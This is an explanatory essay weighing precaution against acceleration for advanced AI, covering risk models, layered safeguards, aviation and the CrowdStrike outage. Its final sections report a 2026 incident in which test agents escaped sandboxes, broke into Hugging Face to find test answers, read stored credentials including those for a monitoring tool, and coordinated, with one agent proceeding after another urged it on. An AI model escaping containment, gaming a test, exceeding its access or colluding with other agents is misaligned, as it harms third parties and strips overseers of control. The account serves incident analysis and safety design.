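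In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Supporters included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). A later copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures.

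The proposal is closer to a moratorium with no fixed end than to a lasting ban, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The pause could still last for decades, like the halt in the Senate's data-centre bill, because nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition.

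These arguments don't apply to AI in general. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), calls other AI vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, wants beneficial applications to thrive alongside targeted rules for the most powerful models. Someone could agree with the optimists about spam filters, fuzzers and medical AI and still sign the October 2025 statement.

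The distinction works only if developers can tell when they are about to cross the line. The Future of Life Institute itself has drawn the line in two places. Its statement describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the wording in Hardin's announcement is "most". Years could separate the two, and a company might pass either one while training a general system for medical research.

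Advocates of restriction also disagree about delay. Miotti argues that slowing down alone would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, because delay would give people time they may need to learn how to control a system that dangerous. Bostrom thinks a short delay can help even if people will eventually invent every dangerous technology.

### Sunstein's objection and his narrower rule

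Cass Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it gives no guidance. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, written for the Cato Institute, he argues that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, a lax limit might kill more than 100 people a year, so precaution seems to require a stricter one. But a stricter limit might raise the price of water and push some households towards untreated wells, so precaution seems to forbid that too. A licensing law for medical AI faces the same problem if it makes developers prove that their product is safe, because regulators should presumably then have to prove that restricting it is safe.

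In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) explains why people overlook this problem. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, and people pay too little attention to how unlikely those dangers are and neglect the wider effects of regulation.

Sunstein still supports precaution against some catastrophes, partly because politicians tend to put off measures with immediate costs and distant benefits (*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, 2006). He returned to the subject in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), with AI as one of his examples. Knightian uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes of a choice but can't assign probabilities to them.

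One rule for such cases is maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is the obvious choice.

But maximin can also be foolish. A society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes might spend everything it had on eliminating one of them. Sunstein therefore treats maximin as a rule of thumb that makes most sense under certain conditions, one of which (the second below) comes from Gardiner:

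1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The catastrophe is a realistic threat.
3. The worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other.
4. Avoiding it doesn't mean giving up extremely large gains.
5. Waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Superintelligence meets the uncertainty condition fairly well. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and he sees no basis for choosing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the probability is unknown, but they treat this as an argument against drastic policies, whereas under Sunstein's rule it is a reason to examine the worst case closely.

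It is harder to settle whether the threat is realistic. Hunt cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Warnings from well-placed experts show that the danger isn't a fantasy, but they can't show that superintelligence is near or that people couldn't control it. I think the condition is met for superintelligence, but not for a program that drafts letters.

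Extinction is worse than anything a delay is likely to cause, so precaution is the safer rule if the ban works. If a ban stopped careful developers but left a secret programme running, extinction would still be possible, and perhaps more likely.

The condition about gains rules out a general ban on AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also deprive people of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People would lose less from a ban on superintelligence, because it leaves existing tools alone, but nobody knows how much good a controllable superintelligence would do. They would lose far less from required tests for frontier models, which meet the condition most easily.

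Waiting to learn more is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but much less so for a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting is imprudent. He includes AI among his examples but doesn't say which measures he means. He is also aware that such reasoning has led to mistakes, since its defenders once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he considers both examples badly out of date. Taleb and colleagues used the ruin argument to call for severe limits on the same crops, but a technology can be new and widespread without threatening ruin.

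### How do optimists reply?

Many optimists think the danger is too speculative to justify a ban. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of supporting an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers important parts of their case unsettled. Long chains of argument are indeed weaker than they look. If a conclusion needs five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 per cent.

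But a 33 per cent chance of extinction would justify very strong precautions. An optimist has to show that the chance is tiny, which is much harder than showing that the argument has gaps. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a model should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Their argument is persuasive only when the danger is credible. Otherwise, anyone could demand a ban by inventing a disaster that nobody can rule out.

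Optimists also point to the benefits people would lose. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It recommends rules for specific applications instead. Such rules would not cover a system that escapes during training, before it has any application.

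Advocates of precaution argue that a delay only postpones the benefits of AI, while extinction would end them. But people who die during the delay would never receive those benefits. Suppose a controllable superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a prohibition postpones it by ten years. The delay would then result in 100 million preventable deaths, or 1.25 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. By this measure, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks ten years of research would halve it should support the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should oppose it.

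The optimists' most serious reply is that enforcing precaution could give states dangerous power. Bostrom thinks that to protect the world against a technology like the easy bomb, states might need to watch everyone all the time. He imagines every person wearing a camera and microphone around their neck, with AI checking the recordings, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that state surveillance would help even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. Bostrom himself acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be a kind of ruin, so the ruin argument also counts against some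 precautions.

Prohibiting superintelligence would require much less surveillance than this, at least for now. Miotti argues that training the most advanced systems takes data centres that use as much power as small cities, so governments could monitor a limited number of large sites rather than billions of people. He wants a coalition of countries to enforce the prohibition, not a global regulator. Anyone who managed to control a superintelligence would probably have more power than any regulator.

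But Miotti expects algorithms and chips to improve until monitoring becomes impossible, possibly within a few years. Governments would then have to abandon the ban or inspect smaller and smaller computers. The danger to liberty would therefore start out modest and grow the longer the ban lasted.

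## Do formal models favour going faster or slower?

The ruin argument counts the danger of developing a new technology, but a society that stops developing it still faces danger every year from the technologies it already has. Several economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that weigh these dangers against each other. The best known is from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), in which the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

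### State risk and transition risk

State risk is the danger per year of living at a given level of technology. For example, every year since the superpowers built nuclear arsenals has brought some chance of nuclear war, even if nobody invented anything new. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level, such as by training an AI system whose abilities nobody yet knows. Bostrom's urn illustrates transition risk, because the danger comes from drawing a new ball.

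A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level of technology, so it accumulates half as much state risk. But it still has to take the same steps, so going faster doesn't by itself reduce the risk from taking them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero as technology improves, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast it improves. If the danger does fall far enough, going faster brings safety sooner. Either way, acceleration doesn't reduce the chance of long-run survival, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. The worst policy is to stop, because the yearly danger then stays the same forever. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

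### Why a middle speed can be safest

A simplified version of their model combines both risks. Suppose society has to cross a fixed range of technology, counted as one unit, at a speed of *g* units per year. The crossing takes 1/*g* years. If state risk adds a hazard of *D* each year, it adds *D*/*g* in total. Let the yearly hazard from transition risk be *K*·*g*^*a*, where *K* is its size and *a* is how steeply it rises with speed. Over 1/*g* years, this adds *K*·*g*^(*a*−1). The cumulative hazard is therefore:

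*H* = *D*/*g* + *K*·*g*^(*a*−1)

The probability of a catastrophe during the crossing is 1 − exp(−*H*), which stays below 1 even when the hazards add up to more than 1.

The answer depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 1, transition risk works like Russian roulette, where six pulls of the trigger are as dangerous in a minute as over a year. Going faster then reduces state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. If *a* is below 1, going faster reduces both. If *a* is above 1, slowing down reduces transition risk, because two experiments at the same time are more dangerous than the same two in sequence, perhaps because nobody can learn from the first before starting the second.

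The table shows a made-up case in which *D* = 0.1, *K* = 0.4 and *a* = 2.

| Speed (*g*) | State hazard | Transition hazard | Total (*H*) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 57% |

A middle speed is safer than either near-stagnation or racing. When *a* is above 1, the safest speed is (*D*/(*K*(*a*−1)))^(1/*a*), which is 0.5 here. A society moving at 0.1 should speed up, and one moving at 1 should slow down. An optimist and an advocate of precaution could therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about how fast the world is moving now.

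Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) is closer to this picture than the 2024 version, which called the supposed trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". They look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which they describe as "typically positive" and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. In a passage of the revision quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, they accept that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, as it does when *a* is above 1. 2PM still concludes that risk "is outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting, but that is true only below the safest speed.

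The formula assumes that society will eventually complete the crossing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if all the danger comes from transition risk, a permanent stop is safest, because society never takes the dangerous steps. When *a* is 1, a lasting ban would therefore work, but a moratorium would achieve nothing unless people used the time to make the later steps safer.

### The Kuznets curve

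Growth reduces state risk in the long run only if the future is safer than the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to be, because the risk of extinction could follow what economists call a Kuznets curve. Pollution, for example, rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

In their model, a planner (an imaginary government that decides for everyone) chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, they badly need to consume more, so the planner accepts new dangers. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds hardly anything to their lives and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety.

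This depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but if it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and total well-being can never pass a ceiling. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. They also assume that safety spending is effective enough that a society could reduce the danger by putting all its new wealth into safety.

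One simulation assumes that the risk of extinction is now 0.1 per cent a year, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is then about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and by the same arithmetic a ten-year standstill would lower it by about as much. So even in this model, a ten-year pause would improve the chance of survival if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The 0.1 per cent figure is an earlier economist's assumption, and with a higher figure the pause would do more to reduce the chance of survival.

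The philosopher David Thorstad criticised a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to a *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected that it tied extinction risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 model the risk also depends on the level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

A more important limitation for AI is that the result applies when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, which reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Like supporters of defensive acceleration, they suggest that choosing which technologies to speed up may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. AI is one technology, and speeding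 it up alone could leave the protections behind. This weakens the conclusion of *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter post about the 2024 paper, that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

The model isn't a case against regulation either, because in it growth makes people safer largely by leading the planner to impose strict rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that their paper doesn't support the view that regulation should never be strict, and they cite Marc Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of that view.

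### Learning before adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion because they ask how quickly industries should adopt a new technology, rather than how quickly technology should advance. They assume that nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, that society learns more over time, and that an industry may be unable to give the technology up after a disaster.

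A hypothetical example shows why this favours a slow start. Suppose ten industries could each gain $1 billion a year for ten years from an AI system. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, in which case every industry that uses it loses $60 billion. If all ten adopt it at once, the expected result is a loss of $40 billion. If one industry goes first and any danger shows within a year, the other nine can adopt the system only if it is safe. The expected result is then a gain of about $61 billion, which a permanent ban would give up.

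In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is usually best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and then speed up. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The potential damage then grows faster too, so it is worth learning more before relying on the technology.

Companies left to themselves would adopt AI inefficiently, because they don't bear all the damage they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, two economists suggest taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after harm, the remedy optimists prefer, works better than prior restrictions in many scenarios, though the result depends on how large the harm is compared with the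 benefits.

The argument for gradual adoption is strongest when a small trial is a safe way to learn. Small trials are often safe for software that approves loans, but less so for a system that could escape during the trial and do as much damage as it would after full adoption.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should keep running an AI system that increases growth but might cause extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat his model as the Russian roulette case, in which speed doesn't affect the total risk, so the question is how far to go before stopping.

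The answer again depends on γ. For a simplified calculation, suppose people value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and call their current well-being 4. If γ is 1, multiplying everyone's consumption by 55 would double well-being to 8, so a planner would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction to achieve it. If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise well-being only to 5, so the planner would accept at most a 20 per cent chance. Most people would probably find both figures shockingly high, partly because the calculation ignores future generations.

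According to Faster, Please!, Jones finds that people should be very cautious about risking extinction for economic benefits alone, but might accept more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the same simplified calculation, doubling everyone's remaining life would justify up to a 50 per cent risk whatever the value of γ.

### Waiting for a safer launch

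Nick Bostrom, whose urn-of-inventions analogy supports precaution, takes the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

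That number is of little use in judging a pause, because people can launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

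Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today. If safety work reduces it by 1 per cent of its current level each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, since people would die during the wait and launching would become very little safer. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it is best to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. If it halves every year, it is best to wait about four years and launch at 3 per cent. Long delays make sense only when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast.

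These results depend on counting only people already alive. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would ignore ordinary deaths and count the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, the nine-year wait becomes about 38 years and the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Bostrom leaves this perspective to later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who read the paper as a case for rushing ahead, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

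Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, with the length depending on safety tests. This assumes that developers can keep the system contained while they study it. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 give some reason to doubt that, since they came from models that companies were still testing.

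In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers danger both from developing AI models and from those already in use. He assumes that slowing down does not change the danger of each advance but prolongs exposure to existing models, so a delay helps only if developers use it for safety research. In his scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops its models along the original path, finishing at most a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

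That is a very good trade-off if the numbers are right, but they come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly risk near 1 per cent and limit the delay to a year.

### Unknown numbers, rivals and an imaginary planner

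The models show which numbers matter, but not their values. In the made-up case above, the safest speed depends on the ratio of state risk to transition risk. With *a* = 2, misestimating that ratio by a factor of 100 makes the recommended speed wrong by a factor of ten. The value of *a* may matter even more, because if it were 1, the fastest speed in the table would be the safest. Researchers could study whether companies have more accidents per AI model when they release models faster, but small accidents might be a poor guide to catastrophes.

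Competition makes even a known safest speed hard to reach. Suppose two developers both move at a speed of 1, where *H* is 0.50. If only one slows to 0.5, the frontier still advances at 1 and *H* stays at 0.50, whereas it would fall to 0.40 if both slowed. The slower developer falls behind without making anyone safer. Gan's model represents a rival only as a deadline, so it doesn't show how the rival would respond.

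Safety research may not solve this problem. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques could therefore lead a developer to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

There is also no planner who can choose one speed for the world and spend the right amount on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. If that continues as countries get richer, the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts may never happen. But the pauses in Bostrom's model need a capable planner too. He warns that a real pause might come too early, exempt the military, or let chips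 and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

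## How do layers of safety measures handle failures?

In practice, the chance of a catastrophe depends on whether a series of safeguards work when needed, though formal models treat it as a single number. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several layers of protection, so that when one fails another catches the problem. Optimists rely on this idea when they say that society can absorb the occasional dangerous AI system, since no spam filter, audit or backup has to be perfect as long as they don't all fail together.

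### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason compared each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but in different places, so a hazard that passes through one slice usually hits the next. An accident happens when the holes line up. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may prescribe ten times the right dose. The pharmacist usually notices, and if she doesn't, the nurse may. The patient is harmed only if none of them catches the mistake.

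In *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are mistakes by the people doing the work, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Latent conditions are created by earlier decisions, often by managers or designers, and do no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a hospital might buy two drugs in nearly identical bottles. Firing a nurse who confuses them would not stop another nurse from making the same mistake. Reason thought organisations could find and fix latent conditions before an accident, whereas nobody can predict every slip.

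### When one cause defeats every layer

Suppose a company surrounds a dangerous AI test with four layers of protection, each of which misses 1 problem in 10. If the layers fail independently, 1 problem in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's failures share one cause, such as a power cut that disables all four layers. This happens in 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of cases. Independent failures add less than 1 in 10,000, so about 1 problem in 200 gets through, roughly 50 times as many as if all failures were independent.

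Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows how it affects how much extra layers help, assuming each layer still misses 1 problem in 10.

| Layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 70 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 200 |

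When 5 per cent of failures are shared between layers, adding a fifth and sixth layer improves safety very little. Cutting that share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent makes the four-layer system more than four times safer.

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 came close to disaster this way in 1983. The plane had three engines and could fly on fewer, but mechanics had left the same small oil seals off all three. One engine lost its oil on the way from Miami to Nassau, and the crew shut it down. The other two then failed. The pilots restarted the first engine and landed with all 172 people alive. A fourth engine wouldn't have helped if the same mechanics had serviced it. Airlines now avoid having one mechanic do the same job on every engine of a plane that will fly far from an airport.

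The arithmetic also understates the risk because it treats problems as random. An intelligent attacker looks for the holes and can try again. An attacker who makes 1,000 separate attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if 1 in 10,000 attempts gets through, and a chance of over 99 per cent if 1 in 200 does.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more layers would always help. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misunderstood what their instruments showed and made the accident worse.

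Perrow argued that a system with two features will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though he thought they could still be rare.

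A new safeguard can make this worse because it adds parts that can interact with others. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose builders added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

People also change their behaviour when they know other layers exist. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that guards may pay less attention if they expect someone else to raise the alarm, and managers may run a system harder once it seems safer. Both effects would raise the share of failures that the layers have in common.

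Researchers at Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Staff there train constantly and report their own mistakes, and even junior members can stop an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove. If a complex system runs for decades without a disaster, he can say that it wasn't tightly coupled enough or that it just hasn't had its accident yet.

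Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons but kept aviation, which he thought people could go on improving. He judged a system by both how likely it was to have accidents nobody could prevent and how bad the worst one would be.

Groups of AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions) seem to have both of his features. They act within seconds and can combine tools in ways their developers didn't foresee. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, add that people in a group have different knowledge and personalities. The resulting friction slows them down but also helps them notice a bad plan. Copies of one AI model have much less of that friction.

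### Commercial aviation

About one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024). The risk of death per boarding fell almost 40-fold while far more people flew.

This is partly because airlines learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach chart and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA's. In 1976, the United States set up a national system for reporting such incidents. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

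Flying is also one of the most strictly regulated activities in the world. To get each type of airliner certified, manufacturers have to show that no single fault could cause a failure that would destroy the aircraft, and that such a failure is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. Some achieve this by using computers of different designs. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software, so one programming error is unlikely to disable both.

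The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules, since engines, radar and flight simulators got better over the same decades. Comparing countries offers a clue, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. In Barnett and Reig Torra's data for 2018 to 2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records faced more than 30 times the risk of passengers in the safest group. Better oversight probably explains some of that gap, but richer countries also have better airports and more experienced crews.

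Strict certification can still fail. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and the US regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The regulator then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first. The regulator grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

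Both sides of the AI dispute can cite this history. Regulators wrote many of aviation's rules after particular crashes, which is the kind of trial and error that Wildavsky recommended. But the rules are binding, and manufacturers bear the burden of proof. Aviation could combine licensing with learning from accidents because each crash was a separate event.

### The CrowdStrike update

In 2024, software meant to protect computers made many of them fail at once. Early on 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for Falcon, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. An error in the update made the computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

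CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, the update had by then disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

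The accident fits Perrow's argument closely. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system so that attackers can't easily switch it off, but this also means that a fault in it brings down the whole computer. CrowdStrike sent its updates to everyone at once because attackers move fast, so nobody had time to notice the problem on a few machines before it reached the rest.

Diversity limited the damage, because Apple and Linux computers kept working, and so did Windows computers with a rival's security software. The common cause arose because so many important organisations had reasonably chosen to buy the same product, without any government forcing them to.

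Regulation might have prevented the crash, but the strictest kind, requiring an agency to approve every security update, would have delayed customers' protection against attacks already under way. A much milder rule requiring staged releases would have been enough. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually disabled, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and could have stopped there. The company introduced staged releases afterwards.

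Recovery took longer than the mistake itself because technicians had to repair many computers by hand. But the repair was simple, and the staff who knew how to do it were unharmed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online within ten days.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Safety measures also failed during tests of AI agents in the summer of 2026. The most serious case began when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, which are computers meant to be isolated from everything else. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

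| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission | Leaders of the later response did not grasp how far the problem went |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert followed when agents overloaded an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
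| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents | Staff stopped the tests and made the connection on 20 July |

The victim therefore stopped the attack before the company running the attackers knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits detection software that uses a language model to pick out real warnings from many false ones. Hugging Face's staff also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

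The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to the test, according to the final count quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers.

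Several layers failed together at OpenAI because the company had not extended the safeguards of its public products to all of its internal tests. It left them out partly to measure the models' full abilities. One missing layer was monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. These are a company's tests of its own products, done with hindsight, but they suggest that the missing layers mattered.

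The agents were not independent either. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's account describes an agent that recognised the attack as unauthorised and held back, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Some agents refused to take part, so the models' training sometimes worked as a safety layer. But if one copy of a model can be persuaded to ignore that training, the training is a weak safeguard for every copy.

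As Reason and Perrow would have predicted, OpenAI recommends in its technical report on the incident that each security goal have several overlapping but independent controls, and warns that agents may attack the controls themselves.

### Guardrails that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's staff first asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers.

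Much as optimists predicted, a restriction aimed at criminals stopped a victim, who used an openly available model instead. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has some stake in that lesson, but it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could approve trusted defenders in advance and keep the filters in place for everyone else.

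Open weights would have removed another layer of safety, though. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the model that had driven most of the attack and locked away the copies. No developer can do that with an open-weight model, and OpenAI expects such models to reach similar abilities soon.

### Who was responsible?

Calling the agents "rogue" can hide the latent conditions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect the test's design and management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

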